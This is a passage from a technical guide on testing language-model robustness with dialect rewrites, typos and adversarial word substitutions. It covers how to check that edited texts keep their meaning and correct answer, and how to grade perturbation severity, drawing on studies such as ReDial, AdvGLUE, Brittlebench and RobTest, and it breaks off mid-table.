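The gap is smaller in recent tests but has not disappeared. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested eight models on a revised version of ReDial, a set of 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming. Each problem has a standard version and a human-written one in African American English. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the models when they reasoned step by step.

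| Model | Standard | African American English | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |

All eight models lost accuracy, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Part of the loss may come from editing, because Yang used a language model to correct the grammar of some standard questions. None of the benchmarks discussed here includes GPT-5.5's successors.

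In Vietnamese, the average score of ten models fell by 2.8 points across the six dialect groups. It fell by 6.2 points for the group from Quang Binh to Hue, but rose by 0.4 for Northern Vietnamese, which is close to the written standard. GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested, lost at most about 2 points in any group. These losses are small compared with the 6.5% of rewrites that reviewers marked as changing the meaning. Unless Tran and colleagues repaired those rewrites, the changes in meaning could account for a substantial part of the drop.

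Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six dialects. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% in standard English, 69.2% in African American English and 68.7% in Singapore English. It scored lowest in Chicano English, at 65.4%, even though that dialect has the fewest changes. This is probably because the standard score covers 11,672 questions, while the Chicano score covers only the 6,772 that the rules altered. Among questions the model answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English caused the smallest loss. Measuring a dialect gap therefore requires scoring both versions on the same questions.

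The paper's reported loss of up to 20% also needs careful interpretation, because it counts only questions that the model answered correctly in standard English. On MMLU, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both standard and Singapore English, yet lost 21.6 points by this measure. The measure counts the model's new errors but leaves out the new correct answers that offset them. For a model this close to guessing, the loss suggests unstable answers more than a dialect penalty.

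A few rules caused much of the drop in scores. Pan and colleagues studied three: "it's" for "there is", a dropped "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all" for "you". On the questions where one of these applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the total drop. Testing features one at a time can therefore show developers what to fix. But rule-based tests may underestimate the full gap, since Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which human-written African American English lowered scores more than Multi-VALUE text did. In the original Multi-VALUE study, the result for Indian English was the opposite, so a score on synthetic text is not a reliable upper or lower limit for the score on human-written text.

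### Can character noise stand in for dialect?

If dialect spellings break words into more tokens, as typos do, random typos might be an easy substitute for dialect text. Srivastava and Chiang tested how similar typos and dialect text are in German, Italian and Arabic. They also continued training Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on standard text, either unchanged or with character errors. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of standard text and tested the classifiers on dialects. The table shows gains over the original model, averaged over three tasks per language.

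| | German | Italian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word: standard text | 1.78 | 1.82 | 5.43 |
| Tokens per word: dialect text | 1.88 | 2.14 | 5.46 |
| Tokens per word: standard text with errors in 25% of words | 1.96 | 1.98 | 5.48 |
| Gain on dialects after training on clean text, in points | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gain on dialects after training on text with errors, in points | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

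The noise only roughly matched the dialects' effect on tokenization. It broke up German words more than the dialects did, but Italian words only about half as much as the dialects did. Arabic tokenization barely changed in either case because the tokenizer already splits Arabic almost into single letters.

The gains also show how far the added errors resemble dialect. Much of the improvement came from extra training on the language without added errors. Adding errors brought a further 3.8 points in German, 0.7 in Italian and nothing in Arabic. This fits the dialects in the data. The German ones differ from the standard mainly in spelling, while the others differ more in vocabulary, and the Arabic ones also in word forms. Even in German, the model trained with errors did much worse on dialects than on the standard language, scoring 71.2% against 95.5% at recognising what a user wants.

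Yang's results also suggest that typos are a poor substitute for dialect transformations. In nine smaller models, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with at most 1.2 for character noise or translation into another language. The small effect of noise is surprising and needs repeating, because one of the edits deleted 15% of characters, which would damage more than half of all five-letter words. Tokenization doesn't seem to explain the dialect gap. When Yang made the models read text one character at a time, the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. Indian and Singapore English also produced fewer tokens than standard English, although Singapore English caused some of the largest losses in other studies.

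### Report density, not severity

Testers can measure how much dialect a text contains in two ways. Feature density is the number of dialect changes per 100 words, and the application rate is the share of eligible places where a rule was applied. Changing "The room was clean but the staff were not helpful" to "Room was clean but staffs were not helpful" drops two articles and adds one plural. These three changes to a ten-word review give a density of 30, and both rules have an application rate of 100% because they were applied everywhere they could be.

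These numbers measure dialect density, not severity. A text with every feature of a dialect can be perfectly clear to its speakers, whereas enough typos make the original impossible to recover. The valid share should therefore stay level as density rises. If speakers find that it falls, the transformation is producing errors, and the tester should fix the rules before attributing failures to the model.

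A better label for the scale is "distance from the standard variety". Ziems and colleagues calculate such a distance by adding up the differences between two dialects' feature values. Chicano English is 0.14 from colloquial American English, about half as far as Indian, Singapore or urban African American English. Another option is to measure how much harder the dialect text is for a language model to predict. For Vietnamese, Tran and colleagues report ratios from 0.93 for the Northern group to 3.33 for the group from Quang Binh to Hue, where a value above 1 means the dialect was harder to predict. That measure depends on the scoring model's training data, and Tran and colleagues warn that it doesn't rank dialects by quality.

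Testers should report the density of dialect features next to each score and state whether it matches real usage. VALUE deliberately applies as many features as possible, so its scores reflect a stress test rather than an average speaker's usage. A tester with a sample of real reviews can count the features in them and set the rules to the same density, which brings the synthetic score closer to how the model would perform for the guests who wrote them.

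## Check that the edited text keeps its meaning and its correct answer

All the methods described so far can change a text's correct answer, so the tester has to estimate how often this happens. This requires human readers to judge the edited texts, or an automatic check that the tester has compared with human judgments.

### Four requirements, and when each one matters

Morris and colleagues distinguish four requirements that an edited text may have to meet: it should keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, overlap closely with the original, and not look altered. They illustrate these with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the first requirement, "Shall I compares thee" breaks the second, and scrambling the spelling ("5umm3r's") breaks the third. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but breaks the fourth,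 because a reader would suspect tampering.

Which requirements apply depends on the purpose of the test.

| Purpose | Same meaning | Correct grammar | Close overlap | Not looking altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday typos | Yes | No | Only as a limit on the number of typos | No, but the errors should resemble real ones |
| Paraphrase | Yes | Yes | No, because new wording is the aim | Preferably |
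| Dialect | Yes | By the dialect's own rules | No | Should sound natural to its speakers |
| Phishing email that evades a filter | Enough to deceive the reader | Usually | No | Yes |

A realistic typo such as "hlepful" fails a grammar and spelling check, and many readers will notice it, but it is still a fair test because users make such mistakes and the hotel review remains negative about the staff. Edited text needs to look unaltered mainly when it has to deceive a person, and not always then. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated document and don't mind that someone has modified it, as long as they can read it.

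None of the four requirements is answer preservation, which every invariance test needs, so a tester has to check that separately.

### How readers rated searched substitutions

Morris and colleagues tested edits from TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. GeneticAttack searches by repeatedly recombining and altering its best candidates. They drew 100 successful edits for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten crowd workers saw each original beside its edited version and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

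The proposed threshold for keeping the meaning was an average rating of 4, or "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, and "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors after the edit in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People shown a mix of real and altered sentences told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

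Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for the swapped words and 0.98 for the whole text, choosing both values based on human ratings, and used LanguageTool to reject edits that added errors. The last two datasets in the table, which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, have no human ratings.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success (%), before → after | Fall in points |
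|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 | 71.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 | 87.9 |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 | 76.0 |
| SNLI | – | 94.5 → 7.2 | 87.3 |
| MNLI | – | 95.1 → 14.8 | 80.3 |

A strict threshold also removes sound replacements, so the fall of 71 to 88 points in the success rate doesn't measure how many of the original successes were invalid. Most of the fall came from the word threshold. Without it, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%. Dropping the grammar check changed the rate by less than two points. The table shows that a success rate means little unless the reader knows which checks were applied. Earlier papers had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but with identical checks GeneticAttack's search did slightly better.

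The thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 suit the vectors and sentence encoder in that experiment, so a tester using another model has to find new ones. Individual texts can also fail even when the average rating is 4. The raters often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common of the five answers.

### How often readers still gave the original label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured more directly whether edited texts keep their correct answers. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers and recruited 378 people. Each person labelled five altered texts and five unrelated originals as positive or negative, in random order. The participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The table also shows how well they thought the edits preserved the meaning,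 on a scale from 1 to 4, and how often they suspected that a computer had altered the text.

| Attack | Correct label (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 1.70 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 1.70 | 55.9 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 1.99 | 68.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 2.07 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 | 65.5 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 2.67 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 | 61.5 |
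| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 2.09 | 63.9 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 2.58 | 59.1 |
| Unaltered originals | 88.8 | – | 21.4 |

BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack take their replacements from masked language models. With BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than guessing. TextFooler's texts kept their labels almost as often as the originals did, but readers doubted that they kept the original meaning. Such texts may be acceptable in a sentiment test even if they are poor paraphrases.

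The share of invalid edits is harder to work out than it looks. Readers mislabelled 28% of the altered texts, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals. Suppose they are as accurate on valid edits as on originals, and let v be the valid share. If every invalid edit reverses the sentiment, then

$$0.8878\,v + 0.1122\,(1-v) = 0.7186, \quad \text{so } v \approx 0.78.$$

If invalid edits instead leave readers guessing the label, 0.5 replaces 0.1122 and v drops to about 0.56. Having several readers label each text would distinguish the two cases, because they would agree on a reversed text but disagree on an ambiguous one.

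The study covers only short English texts of up to 50 words and one task. It also leaves out character edits.

### The filtering behind AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, collected several labels per text while building AdvGLUE, a benchmark of searched edits for five language-understanding tasks. Their procedure for automatically generated edits was roughly this:

1. Search for edits that fool one of three models, and keep those that also fool the other two.
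2. Discard word-level edits that change more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level edits, keep those with the highest BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity.
3. Train annotators on 20 examples with feedback, and admit those who label at least 85% correctly.
4. Have five annotators label each edited text. Keep it if at least four agree and the majority label matches the original one.

Only about a tenth of the edits passed both the automatic filters and the human check. The filters removed 60 to 80% of the edits because they didn't fool all three models or changed too many words, although the paper's abstract says that the rejected 90% changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Of the texts that reached the annotators, 30 to 40% failed for lack of agreement and 20 to 30% because the label had changed, so roughly 30 to 50% passed. That is still a poor result, but a search had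 selected these edits for fooling models.

Typos did better than synonyms. On MNLI, filtering removed 87.1% of the successes of TextBugger, a typo attack, and 97.6% of TextFooler's. Annotators also agreed more about the typos. A standard measure of this is kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Before filtering, it was 0.53 for TextBugger and 0.24 for TextFooler. (These figures use Fleiss's version, for more than two annotators.) For all MNLI attacks together, kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.67 after filtering, but a rule that keeps only texts with at least four matching votes is bound to raise it.

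AdvGLUE's procedure deliberately keeps typos and bad grammar if the annotators agree on the label. Its examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2) include an obvious typo, "bubble" changed to "bybble", and a more serious change, "far less funny than the original" to "far smaller funny than the original". The second edit is ungrammatical, but annotators still agreed that it was negative. AdvGLUE can therefore support claims that edits preserve the label, but not that they preserve the meaning.

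### Two checks from 2026: 99.8% and 67%

Two recent studies of mostly unsearched edits report preservation rates that look contradictory.

| | Brittlebench | perturber |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The same correct answer still holds, and no information needed to reach it is missing | The two texts carry the same message |
| Edits | Typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words | All families suitable for robustness tests, including emotional openings and rewritten JSON Schema |
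| Sample | 2,400 pairs from six multiple-choice benchmarks | 313 pairs from six source texts |
| LLM judge | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Human check | Three experts, 35 pairs per benchmark and edit | None reported |
| Preserved | 99.8% | Mean of 0.67 |

The two figures don't contradict each other, because they are based on different criteria, edits and samples. For example, an emotional opening passes the Brittlebench criterion because the answer stays the same, but Tran's judge often rejected such openings. Tran's average also includes JSON rewrites, for which the six source texts supplied only one or two suitable inputs.

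In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues chose the four edits most likely to damage a question, and the judge found only five failures. Some broke up a logical phrase such as "greater than". Others deleted a word such as "of" or "to" that linked two quantities. For example, deleting "to" from "The price fell to 20 euros" would change the answer, because 20 euros would become the size of the drop instead of the new price.

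The 99.8% figure comes from the judge, and the human data leave some doubt about it. The experts agreed with one another on 89.2% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.714 and a Krippendorff's alpha (a similar statistic) of 0.833. They agreed with the judge on 94.0%. Since the judge flagged almost nothing, people probably objected to most of the remaining 6%. If the experts were answering a yes/no question and each flagged the same share of pairs, 89.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.714 would mean that share was about a quarter. That doesn't fit with 94% agreement with a judge that flagged 0.2%, so the statistics probably don't all describe the same decision. A separate human estimate of the preserved share would resolve the doubt, but Romanou and colleagues don't give one.

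The comparison may also have been too easy. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and both the judge and the experts saw the original next to the edited text. A damaged word is much easier to recognise with the correct spelling beside it, but the model being tested is given only the edited text.

Tran's study has the opposite weakness. It includes a useful control: edits that deliberately change the content, only 15% of which the judge called the same as the original. But with six source texts and no human ratings, we don't know how many of the individual verdicts are right. For example, the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question.

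### Embedding similarity

This check accepts an edit if the sentence embeddings of the two texts have a high enough cosine similarity. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working system that used such a check to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had drifted. The system raised an alarm when the similarity was below 0.60. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in a longer instruction left the similarity at 0.9608, and the check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test.

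Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 as further support for their edits. They used a different embedding model, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a high average is weak evidence if a reversal can score as high. Similarly, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that adding "very well" to a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

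This happens because a reversal often changes only one word, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that this kind of similarity mainly reflects topic, which negation doesn't change. Other edits cause errors too. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), negation accounted for 29% of the cases that embedding models got wrong, compared with about 9% for replacing a word with a more general one. The system that Frias audited did even worse when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed.

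A test that doesn't control for word overlap can also make embeddings look worse than they are. When Frias compared reversals of meaning that kept most of the wording with paraphrases that replaced it, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase in 13 of 18 comparisons. When word overlap was equal, the two best models gave the paraphrase the higher score 79 to 90% of the time. Even for good models, the best threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording, so no single threshold worked. These results come from one annotator and ten pairs per condition. A tester can use similarity to find suspicious texts for a person to read, but not to confirm that the other texts kept their meaning.

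### Grammar checkers and perplexity

A grammar checker can't detect a deleted "not", and it may reject a harmless typo or a correct dialect sentence. It also misses errors that people notice. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers said the edit had introduced errors in 40.6%.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

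$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

A common sentence has low perplexity whether or not it means the same as the original, so a perplexity limit accepts fluent edits that reverse the meaning. The limit also tends to reject typos and dialect, which are often harder to predict. Perplexity and grammar checks are useful for catching garbled paraphraser output, and should be used only for that.

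### LLM judges of meaning

An LLM judge can compare the original and edited texts directly, but it tends to be too lenient. *SECA* (2025) compared a judge with two people who each decided whether edited questions were equivalent to the originals. The judge accepted every pair that either person accepted, but one person rejected 23% of the pairs the judge accepted, and the other rejected 32%.

People also disagree about whether two texts are equivalent. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators checked 150 examples and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.634. The judge agreed with them at 0.680 and 0.639, about as well as they agreed with each other, which is the most such a comparison can show.

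Agreement on harmless edits alone is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge that always answers "same" would get them all right. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should change it. The judges were better at detecting that a claim covered more cases ("this basin" became "all basins") than that it was more confident ("may improve" became "substantially improves").

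That task differs from comparing two texts, but the numbers illustrate how a lenient judge would perform as a filter. Suppose 10% of edits are invalid, and the judge accepts 94.5% of the valid ones and rejects 31.9% of the invalid ones. Filtering would reduce the invalid share only from 10% to about 7.4%.

### A protocol for checking edits

**Different people should check the answer and the meaning.** Those checking the answer should see only the edited text and the task question, such as "Is this guest's opinion of the staff positive or negative?", with "can't tell" as a third option. Nobody should label both versions of the same text. Those checking the meaning should see both versions, with Morris and colleagues' statement about preserving the original meaning. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people call texts similar when they share most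 of their words.

The meaning of "yes" and "no" should also stay the same from the question to the analysis. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people whether a text "respects" grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. They report, to their surprise, that people found fewer errors in suspicious texts and in heavily edited ones. Both results would make sense if the analysis had counted "yes" as an error.

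**The check should sample every perturbation family at every severity level.** Whether an edit keeps the text's meaning and correct answer may depend on the edit's size, so checking light typos doesn't show that heavy ones are valid. The sample should be drawn at random from the texts the model will receive or, for edits found by search, from the texts the search returned. The smaller the sample, the less finding no invalid edits in it shows about the rest.

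| Texts checked, no failures found | Highest invalid share still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A hundred texts per perturbation family and level is a reasonable minimum to check. If five of them fail, the share of valid texts in that group is probably between 89% and 98%.

**Five annotators should label each text, including the originals.** AdvGLUE's rule of four matching votes out of five is a good default for checking that the correct answer hasn't changed, but it also rejects some sound texts. If each annotator is right 88.8% of the time, as on Dyrmishi and colleagues' originals, and annotators' errors are independent, about 10% of unedited texts would fail. Putting the originals through the same procedure shows how much of the loss is due to the edits.

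**Mix in controls with known answers.** About one item in ten is enough. Romanou and colleagues made about 5% of their paraphrase sample deliberately poor, to anchor the low end of the rating scale. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests LLM judges with both label-changing rewrites and harmless ones. Frias's results add that the amount of shared wording should vary within each kind, so that nobody can pass by counting changed words. For the hotel review, a set of controls could look like this:

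| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The room was clean but the staff weren't helpful | We got no help from the employees, though our bedroom was spotless |
| Changed meaning | The room was clean but the staff were very helpful | Everyone at the desk went out of their way for us, and our bedroom was spotless |

Exclude annotators who fail the obvious controls, and leave the controls out of the agreement statistics, which they would inflate.

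**Raw agreement and kappa should be reported together.** When nearly all edits are valid, kappa can be low even though annotators rarely disagree. For example, if two annotators each flag 5 of 100 texts and 2 of those texts are the same, they agree on 94% of the texts, but kappa is only 0.37. Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient for rating scales or when some ratings are missing. The report should also give the number of texts each annotator flagged, so that readers can check the other figures.

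Before relying on an LLM judge, it helps to run it on the texts that people have already labelled and report how many valid edits it accepts and how many invalid ones it rejects. If it rejects too few invalid edits, one option is to add a second judge, as Faghih and colleagues did, and keep only the texts that both accept. This reduces false acceptances but discards more good paraphrases.

**Testers should remove invalid texts or correct their labels before scoring, whether or not the model answered correctly.** A tester who inspects only the model's failures will remove the invalid texts that counted against the model but miss those that counted in its favour, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

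## Grade severity when the meaning may have changed

Heavier edits often leave fewer valid texts, so measuring how much noise a model can tolerate requires a scale of severity and an estimate of the valid share at each step. For images, the scale comes from the software that adds the noise. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) imitates the grain of a low-light photograph at five levels by lowering a simulated photon count from 60 to 25, 12, 5 and 3. Text has no such setting, so testers choose among several imperfect scales.

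| Scale | What it measures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words edited | Edited words divided by all words | Deleting "the" counts the same as deleting "not" |
| Normalised edit distance | Fewest characters to insert, delete or replace, divided by the original length | A good synonym can count for more than a deleted "not" |
| Embedding distance | One minus the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors | It can be tiny when the meaning reverses and large after a harmless typo |
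| Change in tokens | How many tokens differ or contain an edit | It depends on the tokenizer, so one text has different severities for different models |
| Human reading difficulty | Readers' ratings, speed or success at recovering the original | Raters disagree, and a text with a reversed meaning can read smoothly |
| Frequency in real use | How often users' own texts contain such errors | A common error can still change the answer |
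| Accuracy loss of a reference model | How far one model's score falls | It is circular if the tester then ranks models, and invalid items inflate it |

### Three scales on the hotel review

The review "The room was clean but the staff were not helpful" has 10 words and 49 characters, including spaces. The next table grades six edits of it by words edited, by edit distance and by how well a reader could recover the original. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) uses the last scale for errors in scanned text. Its grades are 0 (cosmetic), 1 (an obvious error that a reader can repair from context), 2 (a valid alternative that a reader may notice), 3 (a visible error that a reader can't repair) and 4 (reads perfectly but is false). The ratings here are illustrative, since no panel has rated these texts.

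| Edit | Words edited | Edit distance | Rating | Still negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hlepful" | 10% | 4.1% | 1 | Yes |
| "rooom", "claen" and "hlepful" | 30% | 10.2% | 1 | Yes |
| Delete "the" before "staff" | 10% | 8.2% | 0 | Yes |
| Delete "not" | 10% | 8.2% | 4 | No |
| "staff" becomes "employees" | 10% | 18.4% | 2 | Yes |
| "Although the room was clean, the staff were not helpful" | 20% | 28.6% | 2 | Yes |

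The most severe edit is the three typos by number of words changed, the rewritten sentence by edit distance, and the deleted "not" by recoverability. Deleting "the" and deleting "not" score the same on the first two scales.

Embedding distance ranks the edits in yet another order. Yordanov and colleagues measured seven kinds of edit on 3,500 sentence pairs. Typos changed the second-fewest characters, 1.03 on average, but gave the lowest embedding similarity, 0.775. Abbreviations such as "Dr." for "Doctor" changed the most characters, 7.23, but still had a similarity of 0.894. In Tran's tests, an LLM judge's verdicts on meaning correlated at 0.57 with embedding similarity and −0.37 with edit distance, which is too weak for either measure to replace a check on meaning.

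Tsuji and colleagues graded typos by the number of tokens they affected, from 1 to 16, and found that larger models kept more of their accuracy. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without typos, so all their curves start at 100%. Curves like these exaggerate the damage for weak models, because they count lucky guesses that typos turn into errors but not the reverse. Grading by token count also misses harmful edits that leave the number of tokens unchanged, such as some of Tran's swaps of easily confused words.

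A scale based on real use needs a sample of users' texts and should account for the kind of error as well as the number. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested the language model LLaDA on school mathematics problems. The model scored 37% on problems with swapped letters and 76.5% on problems with typos that people had really made. The real typos left every number intact, which probably explains much of the gap. Heavy levels of perturbation can also go beyond anything users type. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of words with typos from 10% to 40% and 70%, people found the sentences less natural in all seven languages shown.

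Grading edits by how much accuracy a reference model loses puts every family of edits on one scale, but the order of the families depends on the model chosen. In *Brittlebench*, padding hurt Llama 3.1 8B far more than word-level edits did, but barely affected GPT-5. A scale based on Llama would rate padding as severe, so GPT-5 would appear very robust to severe edits. A reference model is still useful in a pilot for finding the range where scores begin to change.

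*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses a similar term with nearly the opposite meaning. Its strong edits redirect support to a different answer, so the model's answer should change. That scale suits directional tests, but such an edit would be an invalid item in an invariance test.

### Levels in published tests

The levels that researchers use are mostly round numbers, and they are hard to compare.

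- **Share of words.** Kodavali and Singh edit 10, 30 or 50% of the words in a question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 10 and 20%.
- **Number of edits.** Ayadi and colleagues use intensities of 4 and 16.
- **Probabilities.** By default, Romanou and colleagues select each word for typos with probability 0.5 and set the probability for each character to 0.5 as well. They merge or split words with probability 0.3, and their padding adds five characters at each end of the text.
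- **Measured change.** Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, sorts most edits into five levels by how much of the text actually changed.

The severity of a fixed number of edits depends on the length of the text. "What is the capital of France?" has six words and 30 characters. Four word edits affect two thirds of its words, but less than 7% of the words in a 60-word question. Ayadi and colleagues cap the number of edited words at the length of the prompt, so intensity 16 affects all six words of the shorter question. Sixteen character deletions would remove more than half of its characters. The examples that Ayadi and colleagues print look mild because each contains a single edit, well below either intensity in their experiments.

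Brittlebench's default typos are heavy, changing about a quarter of all letters if the two probabilities apply independently. Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of edits for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos but changed irregularly as they added padding. Extra spaces and line breaks often did little, while quotation marks caused sharp drops at higher counts. Because more padding doesn't reliably make the task harder, the number of padding characters is a poor measure of severity. A test with only one padding level could give an unusually high or low accuracy.

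Light perturbations can matter too. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, typos and mixed noise lowered one classifier's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. But in a system that accepts only confident answers, that loss fell on the accepted items and pushed their accuracy below the promised target. For a use like this, testing at levels of 2, 5 and 10% is more informative than testing at 10, 30 and 50%.

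Golsefid's approach solves a problem with edits written by a language model, which may be milder than the tester asked for. If a request for level 3 produces a level 2 edit, the edit counts as level 2. The measure of change is

$$m = 1 - \frac{2M}{T},$$

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Deleting "not" from the hotel review gives 4.3% on this measure, about half its edit distance of 8.2%, so a report has to name the formula. Golsefid computes it with Python's `SequenceMatcher`. By default, that function ignores very frequent characters when it looks for matches in texts of 200 characters or more, which can distort the result. Setting `autojunk=False` prevents this.

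### Are smaller edits more likely to be valid?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, built a toolkit, RobTest, on the premise that lighter perturbations are more likely to leave a text valid. RobTest tests a model at several degrees of perturbation and gives the lighter degrees more weight, instead of filtering out invalid texts. To check the premise, three annotators judged 50 successful attacks for each perturbation family and degree. An edit passed if it kept the label, the meaning of the words that determine the label, and the text understandable. The table shows the percentage that passed for seven of the families.

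| Family | Degree is the share or distance of | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, no limit per word | Characters | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Typos, one per word | Words | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 64 |
| Inflection changes | Words | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Synonyms | Words | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Masked-model substitutions | Words | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
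| Syntactic rewrites | Embeddings | – | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Added irrelevant sentence | Embeddings | 98 | 94 | 94 | 82 | 64 |

Within a family of perturbations, heavier edits are mostly less likely to be valid, and perturbation degree predicted the annotators' verdicts better than sentence similarity, grammar errors or perplexity did. This pattern does not hold across families. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms produced valid items less often than putting a single typo in each of 80% of the words. A score that gives the most weight to the lightest synonym edits therefore relies most on a set in which over half the items are invalid.

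Chen and colleagues also report that only 25.5% of masked-model substitutions, 20.0% of synonym edits and 31.5% of typos were valid. These figures appear to be averages over the degrees from 0.1 to 0.8, although the typo figures in the table average 32.0%. The overall figure for typos depends heavily on the degrees tested, since a test at 10% of characters would have found 94% valid and a test at 50% only 6%.

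Brittlebench's typos affect about a quarter of the letters, which is in the range where the share of valid texts in RobTest falls sharply. Yet GPT-5 judged almost none of Brittlebench's texts invalid. Some difference is expected, because RobTest's annotators saw only attacks that had fooled a model, and they rejected texts that were hard to understand. The disagreement is still a good reason to have people check texts with that many typos.

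Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the premise on substitutions of up to 40% of the words in a text and got a different result. Larger edits made texts less clear and less faithful to the original meaning, but edit size did not correlate significantly with whether readers gave the correct label.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. RobTest's annotators saw the original text and its label, and they could reject an edit for changing the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants saw only the edited text when they labelled it. The size of an edit may therefore be a fair guide to whether it preserves the meaning but a poor guide to whether it preserves the answer. The attacks' search method could also hide an effect of size. An attack stops as soon as the model's prediction changes, so a small successful edit may have changed the one word that decides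 the sentiment.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation, but they looked for a linear relationship, in short English texts, on one task, so their result doesn't prove that size never matters. Enough random typos, for example, must eventually make it impossible to tell the label from the text. For a new family of perturbations, a tester can't assume that size matters or that it doesn't, and has to measure the share of valid texts at each level.

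### How RobTest combines the levels

RobTest turns the scores at n degrees into one number. With θ₁ as the score at the heaviest degree and θₙ as the score at the lightest, it sets V₁ = θ₁ and then computes

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t, \qquad t = 2, \dots, n.$$

One row of the published results gives RoBERTa's worst-case scores on film reviews, with typos placed by fixed rules and no limit on typos per word. As the degree falls from 0.6 to 0.05, the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.1, 13.5 and 35.5. The calculation below uses these scores with β = 0.5.

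| Degree | Score θ | Running value V |
|---|---|---|
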